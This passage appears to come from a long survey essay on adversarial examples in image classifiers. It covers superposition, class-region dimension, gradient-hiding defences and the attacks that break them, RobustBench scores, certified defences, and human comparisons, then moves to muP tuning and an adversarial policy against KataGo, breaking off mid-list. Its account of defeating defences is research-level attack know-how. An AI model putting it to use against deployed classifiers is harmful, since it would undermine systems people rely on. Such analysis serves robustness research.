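Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used autoencoders to estimate the number of features themselves. If pᵢ is the share of a layer's total activity that goes through dictionary entry i, the effective number of features is

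F = exp( −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ )

A hundred equally active entries give F = 100, while rarely used entries add little. Dividing F by the number of units gives a measure of superposition. On toy networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

Adversarial training sometimes raises the number of effective features, though it would be expected always to lower the number if robustness required less superposition. In small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, it raised the number by up to 100% with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the later layers gained many.

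Bereska and colleagues say that this contradicts the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. It refutes the simple version, in which a network can become more robust only by storing fewer features. But a wide network might store more features and still arrange them so that they interfere less, and the feature count doesn't measure interference. Their results are also compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis, because sorting ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes is hard for a network as small as ResNet18, and Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to reduce superposition in that case.

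Stevinson and colleagues came closest to testing the cause directly in a trained image classifier. They gave a vision transformer an extra layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the class scores and trained it on CIFAR-10. With two dimensions, the overlaps between the ten class directions predicted well how an attack would affect the scores of the other classes. For example, an attack that made the model label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten.

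So the overlaps influence what an attack looks like. Reducing them made little difference to whether it succeeded:

| Dimensions for the ten classes | Average overlap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The average overlap fell by four fifths, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points, even when the attack had a quarter of the usual budget. After the attack, the most crowded network still classified 20% of the pictures it had previously got right, and the least crowded network 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity, since accuracy under ordinary corruptions such as blur rose along with clean accuracy. The figures also suggest that superposition in this layer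 is not the main reason the network is easy to fool. The earlier layers may still be crowded, and nobody has found a way to remove superposition from all of a full-size network.

### How much of image space each class takes up

Salvatore and colleagues look at the input side instead. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all pictures that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

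{ x ∈ [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of input values, and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c. They sample this set with a search much like PGD, but without a budget. The search starts from noise, with each input value drawn at random between 0 and 1, and follows the gradient that raises the probability of the class, say "cat". Once the network is more than 90% confident the picture is a cat, they keep it and start again from new noise.

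They collected up to a million pictures per class and measured how widely they spread, using the participation ratio:

d = ( Σ λᵢ )² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the pictures along the i-th of D perpendicular directions, chosen so that variations along different directions are uncorrelated. If the pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, d is 10. If they vary equally in every direction, d is D. A second estimate, made as a check, used the distances between each picture and its two nearest neighbours. With a limited number of pictures, that method gives only a lower bound for sets of high dimension.

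| Pictures of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Confident pictures, ordinary network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Confident pictures, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |

The gap is even wider for larger pictures. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was at least 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, gave similar figures whether the caption was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. The pictures the search found looked like noise to a person in both cases.

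Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch "exponential misalignment". If the region for "cat" nearly fills the space, every picture of a dog must be close to it. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the class region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, placed at random in the D-dimensional cube of possible pictures. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

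(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The formula has a simple derivation:

- Along any one direction, the squared gap between two random points in the cube averages 1/6. One of the points here is the centre of the ellipsoid.
- The ellipsoid has no thickness in D − d of the directions, so nothing closes the gap there. These directions contribute (D − d)/6.
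- In the other d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that distance. Only the remainder counts, if there is any.

With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all D dimensions. For comparison, the average squared distance between two random points is 512.

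If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have class regions that are lower in dimension and farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. ImageNet networks showed the same trends. In one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the classes with the lowest dimensions were deer (80), dog (133) and horse (140). For these classes, the search sometimes turned noise into an animal that a person could recognise.

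### What the measured dimension means

A network's confidence changes continuously as the picture changes, so if it is more than 90% confident about one picture, it is also more than 90% confident about every picture close enough to that one. The region of such high-confidence pictures therefore extends in all 3,072 directions, in both robust and ordinary networks. The same is true of people, who still see a cat after a slight change to any of a photograph's pixel values. The figures of 3,060 and 250 describe how the sampled pictures spread, not the region's true dimension.

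That spread depends on where the search begins. A million pictures of pure noise would already have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the figure of 3,060 for an ordinary network suggests that the search changes the noise only a little before the network is confident that it shows a cat. When the search has to go farther, the pictures are more likely to lose the even spread they started with. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects the distance travelled, and the correlation between the two supports the theory less than it seems to. The comparison with people is also less direct, because the figure of 10 for real images comes from photographs and not from a search that began in noise.

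The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about test pictures, but robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident, even about pictures they classify correctly. The search therefore has to find pictures that a robust network classifies as cats with more confidence than it has for most real cat pictures. This would make its class regions seem smaller and more distant even if its decision boundaries were in the same places as an ordinary network's.

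The size of the confident regions also does little to explain why attacks still fool robust networks, because attacks cover much shorter distances than the search did. For the regions with the lowest dimensions, the search travelled an ℓ2 distance of about 24 (a squared distance of about 600). Starting from photographs instead of noise shortened this only slightly. An attack with the usual ℓ∞ budget moves a CIFAR-10 picture an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.7, yet it still fools the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues on about a fifth of the test pictures. An attacker only needs to cross the nearest decision boundary, which can be much closer than the region where the network is 90% confident.

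The trend across 18 networks is weak evidence that smaller class regions make a network robust. Nobody had trained these networks to have smaller class regions, and adversarial training could have produced both the robustness and the smaller regions. The two also don't always change together. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, much higher than an ordinary network's, but the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The pictures it confidently classified as frogs were still spread over almost the whole space.

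A different measure of dimension gives the opposite trend. The measure comes from *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), whose team included two of the three researchers behind the 2026 study. The team took random flat slices through the 3,072-dimensional space of pictures, each passing through a training picture of another class, and searched each slice for a picture that the network would assign to the target class. The larger a class region is, the fewer dimensions a slice needs to hit it. If slices of 50 dimensions are enough, the region has an effective dimension of 3,072 − 50 = 3,022.

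By this measure, networks whose class regions had *higher* dimensions were more accurate and withstood random noise and other common corruptions better. Wider networks and larger training sets were also associated with higher dimensions. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues did not measure accuracy under adversarial attack. But their results show that a large class region is not always a sign of a fragile network. They also warn that the textbook definition of dimension is very brittle, because moving a single point slightly can change the dimension.

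### Trying to reduce superposition or dimension

To remove superposition, a network would have to store fewer features or have wider layers. Widening the hidden layer worked perfectly in the toy classifier, but a large network would need many more weights. For example, a network with five features per dimension would need layers five times as wide to give each feature its own dimension, and so about 25 times as many weights between layers. Gorton and Lewis accept that if superposition is the main cause, the conflict between robustness and efficiency is unavoidable. This might be one reason adversarial training benefits from such large networks.

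Some methods that need less compute also change how crowded a layer is. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half when Bereska and colleagues used it on small networks learning an artificial logic task. It also lowered accuracy, and they did not test attacks. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, increased crowding in the vision transformer of Stevinson and colleagues. As they strengthened the penalty, the number of effective dimensions before the class scores fell from 29 to 6, and the attacks followed the overlaps more closely. A weaker penalty might therefore reduce one source of vulnerability, but they measured the pattern of the attacks, not how often they succeeded. The vision transformer with a wider final layer is a more direct test, and its robustness hardly improved.

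Salvatore and colleagues suggest that new training methods could lower the dimension of class regions, but they don't propose one. Adversarial training lowers it as a side effect, though even in the most robust networks it is still about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. Fort and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks lowered the dimension, by their own measure, and made the classifier more accurate. No other method they tried did both. They did not test whether the combined networks were harder to attack.

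Training a network directly for a low dimension could also achieve one without making the network more robust. Dividing all of a network's class scores by a large constant makes it less confident about every picture, so the region above 90% confidence shrinks and moves away from most pictures. But the class with the highest score stays the same for every picture, so every adversarial example still works.

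## How robust image classifiers have become, and by what standard

The argument that understanding does not bring control depends on the claim that a decade of explanations has not led to robust classifiers. That claim holds for ordinary networks, which still misclassify practically every attacked CIFAR-10 image at the usual limit on pixel changes. But the best adversarially trained networks now classify about three quarters of them correctly. How much this progress matters depends on whether the scores are reliable, what trade-offs the robustness requires, and whether a limit on pixel changes is a good test.

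### How a defence can hide its gradient

For years, researchers kept publishing defences that looked strong and then failed. The usual attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. A value of 118 becomes 112. Changing it to 117 or 119 makes no difference, so the gradient for that value is zero, and the same goes for nearly every other value in the picture. PGD has no direction to move in, and the tester records a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy. But an attacker who raises the value by 3, to 121, makes it round to 128. The classifier then receives a change of 16, so the rounding can even help the attack. (Rounding works better on handwritten digits, which are nearly all black and white.)

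To find such changes, the attacker runs the picture through the rounding step but computes the gradient as if that step did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is good enough over many iterations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this technique and described two other ways in which defences hide their gradients. Some defences change the picture at random before classifying it, so each gradient reflects only one random draw, but an attacker can average over many draws. Others pass the picture through a network repeatedly, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or become enormous on its way back. An attacker can often restate the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

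Athalye's team examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted for 2018, excluding those with proofs. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits their designers had set. Four of the seven were designed for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Without added adversarial training, their accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and the team found no sign that it relied on hidden gradients.

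A tester can often spot a hidden gradient without knowing how the defence works. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who can't. Random sampling shouldn't find errors that a gradient-based attack misses. Allowing larger changes to the picture should make the attack more successful, and allowing unlimited changes should make it succeed every time, because the attacker could swap the picture for a different one. If any of these checks fails, the attack isn't working properly and the defence's robustness score is probably too high.

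### Better tests and the same result

Designers responded by attacking their own defences more seriously, using adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that designers had tried such attacks on almost no new defences in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from the three main conferences, to cover a range of ideas, and broke all thirteen. Most of the defences added no robustness to the network they were meant to protect. The successful attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried, and used only well-known tools. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Twelve of the thirteen teams accepted the results, and the other did not reply.

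One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs are the largest, so the class scores change abruptly and the gradient is unreliable for finding attacks. One network of this kind has 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench, but a stronger attack lowers that to 7.4%. Another, which also had adversarial training, kept only 0.16% accuracy in tests by Tramèr's team. Adversarial training alone gives more than 40%, so adding the defence made the network much less robust. When a defence hides the network's gradient, the attack used in training finds few adversarial examples for the network to learn from.

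*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several later cases. One popular defence cleans each picture with a diffusion model before classifying it. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues showed that the robustness of these defences collapses once the tester computes the gradient through the diffusion model correctly and runs it enough times to account for its randomness. Even TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some training settings. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, since a later attack did more damage to 16 of 20 defended models.

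Tramèr and colleagues thought adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. AI agents have since begun to design some of these attacks. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri describes, one agent broke 75% of a set of simplified practice defences but only 13% of real defences, whose code was left as researchers had released it. An agent with a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones.

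Defences that add a separate detector for adversarial examples have done no better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors and evaded all of them.

### From 0% to 75%

Adversarial training has survived all this re-testing. RobustBench lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks, and nearly all the entries near the top use it.

| Year | CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
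|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Best network of that year | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues (not on the leaderboard) | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Stronger attacks have lowered these networks' measured accuracy by only a few points, whereas the defences that hid their gradients collapsed. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% with twenty steps of PGD, and the leaderboard lists 44.0%. Carmon and colleagues measured 62.5%, and the leaderboard lists 59.5%.

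Progress has slowed, with a gain of 22 points from 2017 to 2020 and 8 more by 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on the leaderboard. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues appears to have the highest score so far, but it has been tested only with AutoAttack.

An AutoAttack score of 75% has already turned out to be too high once. One team added an operation called MeanSparse to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The operation removes small deviations of the network's internal features from their average values. AutoAttack then gave 75.28%, a new record, which *VanillaBench* still quotes. But flattening small variations also flattens the gradient, and an attack that allowed for this reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without MeanSparse.

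Other additions to finished networks have had the same result. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures below come from RobustBench, which keeps a separate list for each dataset. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. A neural ODE is a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation.

| Addition | Score without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best attack |
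|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases the apparent gain became a loss. For the neural ODE, the testers only had to build attacks on the original network and reuse them on the modified one. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks on the leaderboard's networks to stop designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack.

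On ImageNet, the largest jump came from scale. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on a collection of more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. It had a robust accuracy of 71.0% at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network, and a clean accuracy of 83.9%. (The budget is half the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the scores on the two datasets aren't comparable.)

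Adversarial training on this scale would normally take far too much computation. The team did most of it on shrunken images with a weak attack of one or two steps, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with a three-step attack. This still took about 15 times the computation used for the earlier record, but doing all the training at full size with the stronger attack would have taken about 20 times more than that.

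Their smaller runs support the idea that robustness needs a lot of data. With only ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures, a "large" transformer had 55.0% robust accuracy under PGD and a "huge" one had 54.8%. When they added a collection of 13 million pictures and trained for longer, the large model reached 58.3% and the huge one 60.5%. With the billion-picture collection and even longer training, the huge model reached 68.2%, and the gains had not levelled off.

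Image classifiers have become partly robust, mostly because researchers added data and computation to a method that already existed in 2017. An attacker can still fool the best CIFAR-10 network on a quarter of the test pictures, and invalid test pictures account for only some of these failures.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness is less useful if the network makes many more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* measures these extra mistakes by comparing 186 robust networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks. The gaps below are average losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

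| Dataset and budget | Average clean accuracy | Gap to same architecture | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to best, ten most robust only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

The comparison with the same architecture is the best guide to how much adversarial training itself lowers the score, because the best ordinary networks also differ from the robust ones in design and training data. The comparison is inexact because nobody had published a score for an ordinary network with the same architecture for about half of the robust networks, so the benchmark uses a close relative. With exact matches only, the gaps are 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points. A robust network beat its ordinary counterpart in only two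 cases, by 0.4 points each time.

On all four lists, the ten most robust networks are also more accurate on clean pictures than the average robust network. If accuracy and robustness were in strict conflict, as in the toy model with ten thousand weak clues, the most robust networks would be less accurate than average. A more likely explanation is that more data and computation improve both. The amount of data may also explain why CIFAR-100 has the largest gap, since it has only a tenth as many training pictures per class as CIFAR-10.

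Robust networks are still less accurate on clean pictures than the best ordinary ones. The transformer of Wu and colleagues gets 4.2% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, more than eight times the error rate of the best ordinary network (0.5%). The billion-parameter ImageNet network has a clean accuracy of 83.9%, which is 7 points below the best ordinary network (91.0%) but slightly above the median for ordinary networks in *VanillaBench* (82.6%). Two entries on RobustBench reduce the loss of clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. Both reach 95.2% on clean pictures, with robust accuracies of 69.7% and 68.1%.

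### Guarantees that need no explanation

A better attack could still lower any of these scores. Certificates don't have that weakness, and people can obtain them without knowing why networks are fragile.

One example is the randomised smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of a picture. Its guarantee comes from the shape of the noise. Suppose that a share p of all possible noisy copies of a picture get the label "cat". If an attacker moves the picture by an ℓ2 distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. As long as d is small compared with the strength of the noise, σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the copies that the network called "cat" must still be there. In the worst case, the region that the network labels "cat" ends at a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's move. The share of "cat" labels is then still

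Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations on the bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. "Cat" keeps its majority while this is above one half, which is true for every distance below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If an attacker moves the image a distance of 0.5, in any direction, at least 63% of the noisy copies must still get the label "cat".

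This proof doesn't depend on what is inside the network, so it holds whether linearity, fragile features, superposition or something else causes adversarial examples. Smoothing therefore provides control without requiring an understanding of the cause. The network must still recognise pictures under heavy noise, which usually means training it on noisy pictures.

The guarantee is also small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, an ℓ2 distance of 0.58 changes each value by less than three brightness steps out of 255. To cover the usual ℓ∞ limit of eight steps, R has to be 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the classifier would have to give the same label to all but about two in every trillion noisy copies, and nobody can check trillions of copies of each picture. If a tester checks 100,000 copies and they all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.993%. That guarantees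 the label within a distance of 0.95, or a little over four steps per value when spread evenly.

Stronger noise gives a larger guarantee for the same level of agreement. With σ = 1, about 96% agreement would cover the full budget, but the typical noise would then be as large as the difference between black and white, making the picture very hard to recognise. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* points out that the distances smoothing can certify are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see, and that smoothing takes a lot of computation.

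Another kind of certificate works out, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit could take under any allowed change. If the correct class must still have the highest score, the picture is safe. This can deal with an ℓ∞ budget directly, but the calculated ranges grow wider with each layer, and designers have to train the network to keep them narrow. RobustBench has one entry with a proven score, a five-layer network from 2020:

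| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under attack | Proven robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified network, 2020 | 44.7% | 32.6% | 32.2% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | none |

The certified network's true robustness is known to within half a point, because its proven accuracy is close to its measured accuracy under attack. But it misclassifies more than half of clean pictures. Its clean accuracy is 55 points below that of the best ordinary network, the largest loss of any network in *VanillaBench*. The other robust network, which has no proof, classifies more pictures correctly under attack than the certified network does without an attack, so someone who wants fewer errors would choose it. Proofs can also be wrong if the software that produces them is faulty, and Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established verification programs.

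### When the attacker does something else

These results apply only if the attacker keeps to the stated distance. Someone trying to fool a real system can also rotate the picture, shift its colours, compress it, add fog or cover a small area with a patch. Certificates for pixel changes don't apply to these, and adversarial training against one kind of change often gives little protection against another.

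*Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that when researchers tested defences on a wide range of attacks, the best defence was only 3.3% accurate against the attack that hurt it most. Talluri describes the benchmark behind this result, which covers 16 models and nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and notes that the worst-case scores were below chance. These scores depend partly on the strengths tested, because people would also misclassify images that were distorted enough. But some of the defences had been trained against several attacks at once or designed to cope with unfamiliar ones.

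Protection carries over better between different measures of pixel distance. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks only against ℓ∞ attacks, but the largest also scored 70.4% against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, and 46.7% against ℓ1 attacks (which limit the sum of all the changes) with a budget of 75. The best earlier ℓ∞-trained network scored 56.2% and 33.8%. The small budgets probably explain part of this. An ℓ∞ attack on a 224 × 224 picture can already change it by an ℓ2 distance of about 6, so the network had trained on changes that were larger overall, though more evenly spread.

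Since nobody can list every attack in advance, Dai and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call resilience. A resilient system resists known attacks, has some resistance to new ones, and can recover soon after a new one appears, without losing much clean accuracy. This is closer to how people maintain other software, expecting to find and repair faults. Resilience is a reasonable aim for a spam filter, where a few days of extra spam do little harm, but it is much less reassuring where a single error could be disastrous, because someone has to suffer the new attack before anyone can repair the system.

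### People as the standard

Limits on pixel changes approximate the changes a person would ignore, which are harder to measure. The limits are both too strict and too loose, since slightly rotating a picture of a cat changes the pixels far more than they allow, while some attacked pictures within them no longer fit their labels.

Small perturbations can affect people too, at least when they see a picture only briefly. Reznik and colleagues cite work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), among others, in which images designed to control the responses of adversarially trained networks also influenced people's responses. In other experiments, such images affected activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, and those made with robust networks had a stronger effect than those made with ordinary ones. Robust networks must therefore rely on some of the same patterns as human and animal vision.

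A network can share some patterns with people and still draw different boundaries between classes. In an earlier experiment with small pictures, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) generated images on which two networks disagreed, and asked people to classify them. When only one network was robust, people's answers tended to match that network's. When both were robust, the images often didn't look like anything recognizable.

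Reznik's team wanted images that people could recognise, so they used an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. They adjusted the generator's input until one robust ImageNet network was confident that the image showed, say, a lion, and another was confident that it showed a race car. Each participant then chose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the images agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The networks did no better even on images where all ten viewers agreed.

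The design of the experiment didn't force this result. Reznik and colleagues simulated one of the networks judging the images as people do, and the simulated network agreed with people about 86% of the time. The result is also consistent with the networks' robust accuracy, because the images were not small changes to photographs. Adversarial training directly teaches a network only how to classify images close to its training pictures.

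The comparison is a little unfair to the networks, however. The team designed each image to make two particular networks disagree. Nobody can yet tailor images to a particular person in this way, because there is no way to compute how changing a picture would affect that person's judgement. Kriegeskorte has suggested that each person might have weaknesses of their own that experiments like these can't find. The fairest comparison is therefore with networks that had no part in making the images. When the same four networks judged images designed to make the others disagree, they agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time, which is still less often than people agreed with one another.

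Among the 17 networks of this kind, those with higher robust accuracy were not significantly closer to people. With so few networks, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but it gives no reason to expect further gains on the leaderboard to make classifiers see as people do.

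## Other neural network cases that set understanding against control

The argument from adversarial examples depends on other problems with neural networks following the same pattern. Three cases outside image classification test whether they do. With a theory of training, engineers could adjust large networks without costly trial and error. Researchers know which positions superhuman Go programs misjudge, but the programs still lose after retraining. And people can rewrite a fact in a language model without changing the layers where the model seems to store it.

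### Tuning a large network by training a small one

Before training a network, engineers choose its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Too low a rate slows learning, and too high a rate makes training unstable. Testing many rates on a network with billions of parameters is too expensive. Copying the best rate from a smaller network usually fails, because the best rate depends on the network's width, the number of units in each layer. In *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), the best rate for networks trained on CIFAR-10 shifted about tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192.

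A very small network shows why. It multiplies an input x by each of n weights, listed as U, and combines the results using n more weights, listed as V, so its output is (V·U)x. In the standard setup, the weights in U start at a typical size of 1 and those in V at 1/√n. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θV to U and θU to V, where θ is a number that depends on the error. The output is then

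(V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n. The step therefore changes the output by about 256θx at a width of 256 and by about 8,192θx at a width of 8,192, so a step that works well for the narrow network changes the wide network's output 32 times as much.

Dividing every learning rate by the width would prevent this, but other parts of the network would then hardly learn. In a language model, this would happen to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Yang and colleagues instead use a separate rule for each kind of layer, in a scheme called maximal update parametrisation, or μP. In the small example, μP starts the weights in V at about 1/n, divides V's learning rate by n and multiplies U's by n. After one step the output is

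(V·U + θ U·U/n + θn V·V + θ² U·V) x

U·U/n and n V·V are both about 1 at any width. With these rules, the learning rate that worked best for a CIFAR-10 network of width 128 also worked best at width 8,192.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once. The resulting model outperformed the published model of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large, though some of the gain may have come from other changes, such as higher numerical precision. For the 350-million-parameter BERT-large, each trial on a 13-million-parameter version took about 1/220 as much computation as a full training run, so 256 trials took little more than one run. The test loss fell from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683. When the team copied settings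 without μP, training broke down.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that many openly documented language models have used variants of μP, and that some commercial ones probably use something similar. Researchers are still extending μP to new designs, as in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

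Simon and colleagues count μP among the successes of "learning mechanics", their name for the emerging theory of deep learning. They compare μP to the Reynolds number in physics. An engineer can use a pipe's diameter and a fluid's speed, density and viscosity to predict whether the flow will be turbulent, even without being able to calculate the fluid's path. Similarly, researchers can use μP to work out how to adjust a learning rate without predicting what the network will learn. Simon and colleagues call such results "local theories", which are useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole model.

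### Why μP works better than its theory predicts

The derivation of μP describes the limit of infinite width, but real networks have finite width. For tuning to carry over, the best learning rate has to settle at a small width while the loss is still improving with width. If the loss had stopped improving too, there would be no reason to train the large network. Yang and colleagues could not explain why the learning rate settles first. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) conjectures that a few directions in the training process determine the best settings. According to *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026), Hayou has proved that the best learning rate converges under μP, but only for linear networks.

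Kosson and colleagues found a more serious problem with μP, which makes updates smaller relative to the weights in wide layers. It does this because it assumes that an update lines up with a layer's inputs better than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. When they trained language models, this factor soon fell to about 1 at every width. Wide layers then need relative updates as large as those in narrow layers, so μP's updates are too small.

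Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, corrects this. In the usual software, lowering the learning rate also weakens the decay. If engineers keep the decay at full strength, the updates in wide layers gradually grow back to the right relative size. The learning rate then carries over well, whereas with the usual form of decay it carried over poorly in longer runs. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly acts as a gentle start to training, and they largely reproduced its benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning.

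Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and their version of the ordinary setup for a standard language model. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from giving the embeddings a higher learning rate. Making this one change to the ordinary setup removed its instabilities, and reversing it in μP brought them back.

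This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it supports part of the original theory, because Yang and colleagues had warned that embeddings would hardly learn if engineers lowered every learning rate with width. Some of the theory's assumptions fail in practice, but it was right about something engineers could change, which gave them control before anyone fully understood why it worked.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

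In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns mainly by playing against itself and is normally far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring, and can lose the whole group without detecting the threat. A program trained to exploit this weakness won 97% of its games against KataGo, although it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. Several other leading Go programs had the same weakness.

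This should be an unusually easy weakness to fix, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* An attacker can only make legal moves, good play doesn't conflict with robust play, and people can easily teach a beginner how to respond. The team tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had been adding ring positions to its training since December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its practice games began from such positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did.
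- Tseng's team put KataGo through nine rounds of defence and attack. In each round they retrained it, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker, and then retrained the attacker to beat the new version.
- They also built a program around a vision transformer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. Its developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups.

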